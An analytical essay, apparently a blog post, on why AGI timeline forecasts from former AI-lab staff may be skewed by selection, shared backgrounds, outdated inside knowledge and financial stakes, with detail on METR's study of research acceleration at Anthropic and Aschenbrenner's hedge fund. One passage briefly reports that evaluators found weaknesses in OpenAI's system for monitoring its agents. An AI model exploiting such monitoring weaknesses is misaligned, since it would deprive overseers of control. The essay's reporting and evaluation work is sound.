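People who think AGI is a century away seldom apply for jobs building it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for this effect in an older collection of AI predictions and finds that the median forecast of people working on AGI is about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers.

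AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that a gap like this can appear even if nobody's judgement is biased. For example, five researchers might guess 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050 when the right answer is 2040. If only the three with the earliest guesses take jobs at labs, the average forecast inside the labs is 2035, which is five years too early, even though the average of all five guesses is correct.

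Expertise could also explain the gap, since people who work on AGI may know something other researchers don't. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, leaders of AI companies lean bullish, but they also see the next generation of systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. So people who joined labs because they expected fast progress may have been partly right.

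Whether someone leaves probably depends more on how dangerous they think AGI will be than on when they expect it. An employee who expects AGI in 2028 and thinks it will be a disaster may well resign, while one who expects it that year and thinks it will cure diseases has good reason to stay. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Meanwhile, the company as a whole had added nearly 1,000 people in just under a year and employed 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Those who left were too large a share of OpenAI's safety researchers to be a small fringe, so they may represent that group quite well, though they may represent the company's engineers poorly.

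Most people who leave a job say nothing publicly about it. A researcher who resigns expecting AGI in two years may feel a duty to warn people, while one whose median forecast is 2045 has little to announce. Audiences also prefer to repeat early dates because they are more exciting.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and 200 of them expect AGI within three years. Of those 200, 5% leave and speak in public, compared with 0.5% of the other 800. The last row of the table shows what happens if both groups leave and speak at the same rate.

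| | Expect AGI within three years | Expect it later | Share with the short timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Speakers, at rates of 5% and 0.5% | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Speakers, if both rates are 5% | 10 | 40 | 20% |

If staff who hold a view are much more likely to speak out than those who don't, a view held by one in five of the staff can become the view of nearly three-quarters of the speakers. The speakers are a fair sample if both groups are equally likely to speak out, even when 95% of the staff stay silent.

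The effects of these filters multiply. If journalists also give each speaker with a short timeline twice as much coverage as each of the others, the ratio of 10 to 4 becomes 20 to 4, and 83% of the coverage goes to short timelines.

A listener can run the calculation backwards. The speakers divide 10 to 4, or 2.5 to 1. People with short timelines were ten times as likely to leave and speak, so dividing by ten gives 0.25 to 1, which matches the original 200 to 800. The listener doesn't need to know how many people leave each year. They need only the relative rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

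| Staff with short timelines are | Share of all staff that 10 speakers out of 14 implies |
|---|---|
| Half as likely to leave and speak | 83% |
| Equally likely | 71% |
| Twice as likely | 56% |
| Five times as likely | 33% |
| Ten times as likely | 20% |

Nobody has published this rate for any lab or can work it out only from the former staff who speak publicly. A researcher could estimate it by contacting a random sample of former staff, including those who have never given an interview. A lab could get a better estimate by asking all employees for a forecast when they join and again when they leave.

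Some former staff were subject to fewer selection effects than others. Aschenbrenner didn't choose to leave OpenAI, which dismissed him. He did choose to publish his forecast, however, and the company may have been quicker to dismiss someone outspoken.

### What the people who stay believe

Another way to correct for the filters is to ask current staff. Anthropic polled its employees from 9 to 12 August 2026, and 1,334 answered. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those of 10,980 US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

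*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary by 박정환, notes several differences between the two samples. The staff came from every department, and Anthropic did not weight their answers. The adults had signed up for an online panel, and the polling firm Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the US population. Adults could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12 to 21% of adults answered "don't know", and the reported percentages exclude them. If 12 to 21% gave that answer about Nobel-level discoveries, then 31 to 34% of all the adults surveyed expected one by 2030, rather than 39%. When Morning Consult repeated the poll in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

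Anthropic's headcount in November suggests a response rate of roughly a quarter, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in August. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer, but that can't explain the whole gap. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees and those who didn't respond were no more optimistic than the US public, 53% of all staff would still have expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff were also answering their employer, about three months before it sold shares to the public, which is harder to correct for.

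AI might make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do most office jobs, so such a discovery wouldn't amount to AGI. Another question in the survey comes closer to describing AGI. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. Both questions were about what AI would be able to do, not whether anyone would use it that way.

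Most Anthropic staff appear to believe that something near AGI will arrive by about 2030. Selection can't distort a majority opinion very much. If 60% of staff hold a view and are ten times as likely as the rest to leave and speak, 94% of the speakers will hold it. A listener who concludes that most staff agree with the speakers will be right, though too confident. But some who expect something near AGI by 2030 may not expect it by 2027, Coxon's earliest date, so that date may still be a minority view among his former colleagues.

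The survey also can't separate the effect of working at a lab from the effect of choosing to work there. Both groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have had different experiences of AI's capabilities. This is plausible because staff use the most advanced models every day. However, people who expected rapid progress before they joined Anthropic would give the same answers.

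An older poll suggests that joining a lab selects for unusual views. As of 2020, OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that half of them predicted AGI within 15 years, or by 2035. They voted before OpenAI released GPT-3, so they can't have based their predictions on the results that impress lab staff today. Their individual estimates varied widely, which is another reason not to treat one former employee's forecast as representative of a lab.

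Experts from outside the labs still give much later dates than lab staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, puts the median expert's date for AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster's at 2047. Part of the gap between these experts and lab staff comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which is stricter than most. It requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations, across all sectors, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

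Polls of current staff rarely include a question about when AGI will arrive, and *Pacing the Frontier* didn't include one either. If OpenAI still holds its annual vote, publishing the results would show how unusual its former employees' forecasts are.

### Filters that favour later dates

People who doubt the current approach also have reasons to leave. Sutskever thinks AI needs new research more than bigger computers, and now runs a company based on that belief. Four of the nine best-known former staff, including him and Karpathy, gave wide ranges or dates a decade or more away, although one of the four, Christiano, has since become much more alarmed. So people who leave do not consistently have short timelines.

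*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides a rare direct comparison of people who stayed and people who left. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs and four who used to work at one. Most of the current lab staff thought there was already a fairly clear path to AI that can automate AI research. The former staff had mixed views, and several of the academics expected major obstacles.

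If that pattern holds more widely, leaving selects for doubt rather than for short timelines. But four people are far too few to establish it, and the sample wasn't random. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or through contacts the interviewers had made in an AI safety training programme. The study does have one advantage over a list of famous resignations, which is that it could include people who didn't want publicity, because the interviewers approached the former staff and kept them anonymous.

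People with the shortest timelines may also stay because of them. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 has perhaps two years to influence it, and may think they can do more by working inside the lab than by talking to newspapers. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as reasoning much this way, and Hubinger still works there despite his own fears of extinction.

Money can have the same effect. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. An employee who believes AGI will soon make the company far more valuable expects to lose more by leaving before their shares vest than a colleague who expects progress to stall.

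Some people at frontier AI companies publish their views without leaving. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI might accelerate its own development. The public has to infer less from resignations when current staff publish their views more often.

These pressures could make people with short timelines more or less likely to leave than their colleagues. Which effect is stronger probably differs between labs and from year to year. Resigning in protest should be less necessary now that staff can raise concerns internally.

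### Do former colleagues count separately?

Many of the people who warn that AGI is near knew one another before they became well known. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which donations and careers help others most. Its members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner worked in these circles before they joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo at the Center on Long-Term Risk and Aschenbrenner at FTX's philanthropic arm.

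People in the same circles read the same essays and hear the same rumours. Some researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs, and that people at similar institutions tend to think alike. Managers at the labs encourage discussion of AI that improves itself. In academia, according to one PhD student, raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Colleagues may therefore influence academics' scepticism as much as they influence lab researchers' confidence.

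Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than it looks, and a standard formula shows how much weaker. Suppose half the variance (spread) in each forecaster's error comes from a source they all share, such as a misleading benchmark. Then the average of ten forecasts is only as reliable as the average of 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding 90 more forecasters from the same group raises that to just under two.

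The figure of one-half is invented, and nobody has measured the true figure for former lab staff. But some links between their forecasts are documented. Hinton became more alarmed in November 2026 after hearing Christiano, and METR's study of Anthropic influenced both Christiano and the AI Futures Project. Treating these as three separate warnings would count METR's study more than once.

People with similar backgrounds can still reach different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* together, yet their August 2026 medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. The safety community also disagrees bitterly about the labs. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

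A common background also does not make an argument wrong. Effective altruists may have taken AI seriously early because they had good reasons to, and people who reason well from the same evidence should often agree. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs had repeatedly seen the arguments against rapid progress proved false. If that is why they agree, their agreement reflects what they have learned as well as their social ties.

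Readers can check Aschenbrenner's arithmetic or the code of the *AI 2027* model without knowing the forecasters' social circles. A forecaster's background matters more for the parts of a forecast that nobody else can check, such as how impressed Kokotajlo was by a new model, or Karpathy's feeling that the remaining problems will take a decade.

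## How quickly inside knowledge goes out of date

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he brought his forecast forward. He had left OpenAI about two years earlier and was presumably using the same model as any paying customer. People who leave a frontier lab take with them what they know on their last day. The lab then releases the models they worked on, changes its plans and hires people they have never met. How long their knowledge stays useful depends on what it is about.

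### From secret to public

Test results from unreleased models probably go out of date fastest. Anthropic's staff began using a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. An employee who resigned in early March would have known something important about AI that outsiders didn't, but only for about a month. Other secrets lasted longer:

| What insiders knew | Known inside from | Public from | Gap |
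|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had begun a large new training run | 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 11 days |
| How capable Claude Mythos Preview was | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's private estimate that AI had made its research almost twice as fast | August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | About 3 months |
| How capable GPT-4 was | August 2022, when training ended | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
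| OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models | Mid-2023 | 12 September 2024 | More than a year |
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested equity | 2019 | May 2024 | About 5 years |

These few cases suggest that insiders know about a finished model weeks or months before the public does, and about a promising line of research a year or more before. How a company treats people can stay secret until a journalist obtains the documents. The true gaps are probably longer on average, because the table can't include anything the labs are still keeping secret.

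A release also shows what a model can do but not how the lab made it. OpenAI released o1 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a method for training a similar one in January 2025, about a year and a half after the experiment that convinced Pachocki. Until then, people who had worked on o1 still knew something useful to a competitor.

Even a lead of a few months can matter to a forecaster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that Mythos was a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged pace of progress, but that argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's employees and anyone who had just left could therefore see a change in the trend that outsiders couldn't.

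Faster progress also makes knowledge of models go out of date sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If that is right, someone who left that month had missed nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace by October 2026.

### People who left OpenAI in early 2024

Five of the best-known forecasters left OpenAI between February and May 2024, before it released o1. The most valuable thing any of them could have known was that reasoning models worked and would probably keep improving. Sutskever, as chief scientist, was well placed to know this, but it is less clear how much Saunders or Kokotajlo knew. Some of this may also have leaked before they left, because Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level maths problems.

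Most of the five published their forecasts after o1 came out:

| Speaker | Left | Forecast published | Time since leaving | Major OpenAI releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 months | GPT-4o |
| Saunders | February 2024 | September 2024 | 7 months | GPT-4o, o1 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | April 2025 | 12 months | GPT-4o, o1 |
| Sutskever | May 2024 | November 2025 | 18 months | o1, o3, GPT-5 |
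| Karpathy | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 months | GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 |

Only Aschenbrenner published while the results behind o1 were still secret. He predicted that models would improve a great deal by thinking for longer, and OpenAI proved him right three months later. He may have drawn on what he saw at work, though the evidence he cited was public.

When Saunders testified, his main evidence, o1, had been available to ChatGPT subscribers for five days. By the time *AI 2027* appeared the following April, DeepSeek had also published a method for training similar models. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI could still help him imagine how a lab makes decisions under pressure, which matters in a scenario about a lab, but he could learn little from it about the latest models.

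Sutskever's and Karpathy's doubts have gone out of date more slowly because they concern how models learn, which researchers can study without access to a lab's newest results. But if a lab had found a way in mid-2025 for models to keep learning from experience and kept it secret, both men might still have described the problem as unsolved. Former employees can easily miss breakthroughs or disappointments that come after they leave. For example, anyone who left OpenAI before Tworek's team saw the limits of reinforcement learning would have missed that finding.

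Former staff can keep up through people who still work at the labs, as Kokotajlo's team did for its April 2026 update. These contacts can know more than any outsider, but a listener can't tell how old their information is or whether several of them are repeating the same rumour. The team shortened its forecasts again in November. Kokotajlo had learned more about the pace of research inside a lab from a public report by METR, an outside evaluator, than from his own time at a lab, and Lifland and colleagues named that report as the biggest single influence on the new forecasts.

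### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave the team free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to them.

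METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them, so that unreleased and public models could appear on the same timeline. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as different relative difficulties for the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before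 late 2025, which could make its later progress look more dramatic than it was.

METR therefore also relied on other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This is weak evidence about work that is hard to specify or grade, and models already get almost everything right on many of the benchmarks.

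METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

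Forecasters need to know whether hiring or AI explains a company's speed-up, because a company that speeds up by hiring has to keep hiring, whereas a speed-up from AI could lead to further speed-ups. METR found that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

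### Twelve times faster or twice as fast?

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number when METR asked about their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Still, somebody who resigned that month could have told a newspaper in good faith that AI had made researchers 12 times as productive, and most readers would have assumed that AI was improving 12 times as fast.

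Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the study or see the redacted evidence, explained how both numbers could be roughly right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since training compute isn't growing any faster.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two to three times would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold. That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but both figures are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

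Her calculation is a good reason to prefer company-wide data to an individual's impression, even if that person has only just left. Employees know how much faster their own work has become, but they can't tell how much of that gain the company loses waiting for training runs, or how many of the extra experiments lead nowhere.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but wrote that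 many of its conclusions matched his own.

METR was allowed to state where redactions affected its conclusions, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers have to rely on the judgement of former staff bound by confidentiality agreements in a similar way. But few resignation posts include any of the information that METR's readers have about who did the work, how long it took, which kinds of evidence are missing and what the main estimate would be under other assumptions.

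METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. During the study, one of its team members discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on this, but outsiders had good reason to ask about it.

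Access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup might plausibly have passed two overall. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

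In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Someone who resigned in July could have raised the same concern much sooner, though probably without the figures to support it.

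Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have believed what insiders were already telling them, and points to estimates of the speed-up that Anthropic had published itself. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's tests. It estimated about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

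Insiders had the direction right, as Mowshowitz says. But forecasters reasonably gave more weight to METR's report, even if they should have partly adjusted their forecasts earlier. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from appearing to pull ahead, and employees who resign in alarm seldom give a number. METR had no shares to sell, and it tested how much its estimate depended on its assumptions.

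### OpenAI's figures and the evaluators who stay

OpenAI has published figures on its own research without an outside study. Its September figures covered how much work its agents did but not how often they succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives success rates for research tasks that staff assigned to the agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

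Anyone who left OpenAI in March would therefore remember agents that failed at more than three-quarters of such tasks, and seven months later that memory would be badly out of date. An employee's impression would also depend on their job, so two people who resigned on the same day could honestly disagree about how close AI was to replacing them. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

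By November the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the August figure. This measures usage, which wasteful agents would raise just as useful ones would. OpenAI also chose what to count and what to publish, as Anthropic did with its own figures.

Outside evaluators may be able to make such choices less one-sided if they stay long enough. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential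 information and ask for delays.

METR has already disagreed with a lab that gave it access. In May, after a review that drew on non-public material, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and wording, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

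Evaluators' knowledge also goes out of date. METR published its study of Anthropic only a week after its access ended. But Bot Mutiny points out that when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, they were describing the system as it stood on or before 21 July. The report came out three months later. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hadn't verified this.

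Outsiders can now get more up-to-date facts about models and the pace of research from these evaluators than from most former staff. Former staff remain useful on questions that a company keeps out of an evaluator's scope. For example, Anthropic dropped METR's check of how much computing power goes to safety, but Jan Leike addressed a similar question about OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

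Knowledge of a company's priorities stays current longer than a test result, because companies don't change their priorities with every model. But it still reflects the people who worked there at the time. OpenAI more than doubled its staff between October 2023 and October 2024, so someone who left at the start of that period had never worked with most of the people there a year later.

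## Companies, funds and nonprofits founded on a forecast

As former staff's inside knowledge goes out of date, their current work increasingly influences what they say. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, Sutskever a company and Kokotajlo a nonprofit, and each organization depends partly on its founder's beliefs about AGI. Founding an organization on a forecast suggests that the forecaster believes it, but also gives them a reason to keep repeating it, because it attracted their investors, employees or donors.

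### From an essay to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner launched an investment firm, Situational Awareness LP, alongside his essay of the same name in June 2024. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had put almost all his own wealth into the fund. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview that accompanied the launch.

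A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed the essay's themes in a talk to the whole company, before he had a fund to promote. But he launched the fund so soon after his dismissal that some former colleagues suspected he had begun planning it while still at OpenAI. Some people who worry about AI's dangers thought he had sold out by turning their warnings into a pitch to investors.

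Aschenbrenner's fund began in November 2024 with just over $100 million and had more than $4 billion by the start of 2026, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Duprey (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* that it gained 439% between January and early July 2026. Aschenbrenner had bought shares in chip and data-centre companies, largely with borrowed money, and had bet against software companies such as Salesforce, which he expected AI to make obsolete.

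In July investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and his shares fell sharply. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). An investor who puts in $1 and borrows $3 holds $4 of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out the investor's $1. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders who had worked out what the fund owned bet against the same shares. On 30 July the fund sold most of its public portfolio to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at more than 10% below market value.

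The fund lost 67% that month. A $100 investment made at the start of the year was still worth about $189 at the end of September, but one made at the start of July was worth $35.

Reports of the fund's size differ widely. Roytburg puts its peak at $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says only that it managed more than $20 billion. If a 67% loss left the fund with $10 billion, the figure Roytburg reports, it held about $30 billion beforehand, assuming investors neither added nor withdrew money. The Free Press estimated the loss at $35 billion, which matches a fall from $45 billion to $10 billion, but that would be a 78% loss, not 67%.

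### What the quarterly filings leave out

Large investment managers in the US must publish a list of holdings, called a 13F, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Many investors study and copy Aschenbrenner's. A 13F covers shares that trade on US exchanges and options on them, but not private companies, most shares listed abroad, loans or short sales (bets that a share will fall). Aschenbrenner's filings therefore didn't show the loans that nearly destroyed his fund, its Korean-listed shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, or its stake in Anthropic while that company was private.

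Options also make the fund's filings easy to misread. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The filing lists a put at the value of the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the fund paid for it. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counted $13.68 billion of holdings at the end of March, including $8.46 billion of puts on chip companies. The fund owned only $3.9 billion of actual shares, according to Arkolith, a site that tracks these filings. The total is therefore not the size of Aschenbrenner's bet on AI, and the puts don't necessarily mean he had turned against chips, since a put can also insure shares that the filing doesn't list.

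The fund's next two filings showed its reported holdings falling by 92% between June and September, as Beren (2026) explains in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*. The fund was up 88.5% for the year, and most of its remaining money was in private investments, but the summary of *13F-Filing* (Klotter, 2026), a German article, misreported the drop as a 92% loss of the fund's value in 2026. The September list of holdings was more than six weeks old when it appeared. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the fund had bought back into AI shares and options before prices fell again in October, so outsiders could not tell from the filing what it owned by then.

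### Why profits don't confirm the date

Most of the fund's known bets would pay off in an ordinary AI boom:

| Bet | What has to happen for it to pay | How well it tests AGI by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (SK Hynix, Kioxia, SanDisk) | Data centres need memory faster than factories can make it | Hardly at all |
| Power and data centres (Bloom Energy, Fluidstack) | Companies keep building data centres | Hardly at all |
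| Anthropic | Its revenue grows faster than investors expect | A little |
| Against software companies | AI replaces their products | Somewhat |
| Against Nvidia and other chip designers | AI designs chips as well as their engineers do | Fairly well |

Some of the fund's gains had even less to do with AGI. In early 2025 it disclosed about $459 million of Intel call options, which gain value when the share price rises. Intel's shares climbed that summer after the US government and the chip designer Nvidia invested in the company.

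Aschenbrenner's reputation can also raise the value of what he owns. When the success of the Chinese model R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, his fund bought while others sold. Goldman reports that a major technology fund kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." If enough people follow him, his shares rise in price whether or not AGI is near.

For the same reasons, July's loss is not evidence against his forecast. AI models kept improving while his shares fell, and he might have withstood the fall if he had borrowed less.

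The last two rows of the table come closest to testing the forecast, because they depend on AI doing skilled work that people do now. But the software shares he had bet against rose by roughly 30% in July, and the fund stopped selling short. He still expects AI to erode Nvidia's advantage, though the fund has no obvious way to profit from that unless some of its remaining options are puts on Nvidia.

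His forecast for the price of renting computing power would be a better test. He expects that by 2029 it will rent for $26 per kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, while the market expects $1.66, according to 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). He argues that the price should reflect what the computer's work is worth, which could be hundreds of dollars per kilowatt-hour once AI can do an expert's job. A contract to rent computing power in 2029 at the price the market now expects would pay almost sixteenfold if he is right. It would pay little or nothing if AI remains a helpful assistant and supply keeps up with demand. However, this would test whether AGI arrives by 2029 rather than by 2027, and a chip shortage could also raise the price.

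### The investor letter of November 2026

On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter, which soon leaked. In it he predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Faisal is more cautious, saying that Aschenbrenner finds the date plausible but highly uncertain. He also expects roughly three years' worth of progress in 2027, with a range of two to six.

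Aschenbrenner forecasts that Claude will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). He says he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data. He also concedes that researchers with AI may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, since experiments need scarce chips.

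Aschenbrenner has strong reasons to sound confident. His investors have just lost most of a quarter's capital, and he is considering raising more money in 2027 and borrowing again, Hedgeweek reports, citing the Financial Times. About half the fund is in Anthropic, which it first backed when the company was worth about $60 billion. At the price of Anthropic's first share sale, that investment had grown 14.8-fold. He is also married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. The letter predicts that Anthropic could become one of the world's most profitable companies by the end of 2027. בליזובסקי (2026), *מכתב שדלף צופה קפיצת ענק בבינה המלאכותית ב־2027*, warns in its headline of his clear financial interest. The Israeli article checks the forecasts against official data.

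But financial interest alone can't explain the dates he forecasts, because the AI Futures Project has no fund to promote and also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both he and the project rely heavily on METR's study of Anthropic.

His money depends more directly on another claim in the letter, that OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To show that this is possible, he calculates that it would be enough for 50,000 people to each spend $20 million a year on Claude, which is about what his own fund spends. According to Duprey, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS warns that competition between AI developers could cut prices faster than costs fall. Aschenbrenner's investors could then be disappointed even if AI advances as fast as he expects.

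### What the companies' plans imply

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Since then, such expectations have helped make Anthropic's shares extremely valuable.

Starting a new lab is an odd choice for someone who expects the existing ones to reach superintelligence within three years using their current methods. People who found new labs presumably think either that AGI is further off or that their rivals are missing something. Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seems to think both. The company planned to make safe superintelligence its only product and sell nothing before then, so investors would have to support it until its research succeeded.

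Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, which would last seven years if it spent, say, $1 billion a year. Sutskever forecasts AI that learns as well as a person between late 2030 and late 2045. At that rate of spending, the company would need more funding or a product to sell to last through most of that range. He has said he might release AI gradually, and Globes reported this year that the company could soon unveil a language model.

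Tworek has also founded a company, Core Automation, to work on models that keep learning after their initial training, which fits his complaint that current models can't learn from failure. If he still expects AGI by 2029, that leaves about three years to solve the problem.

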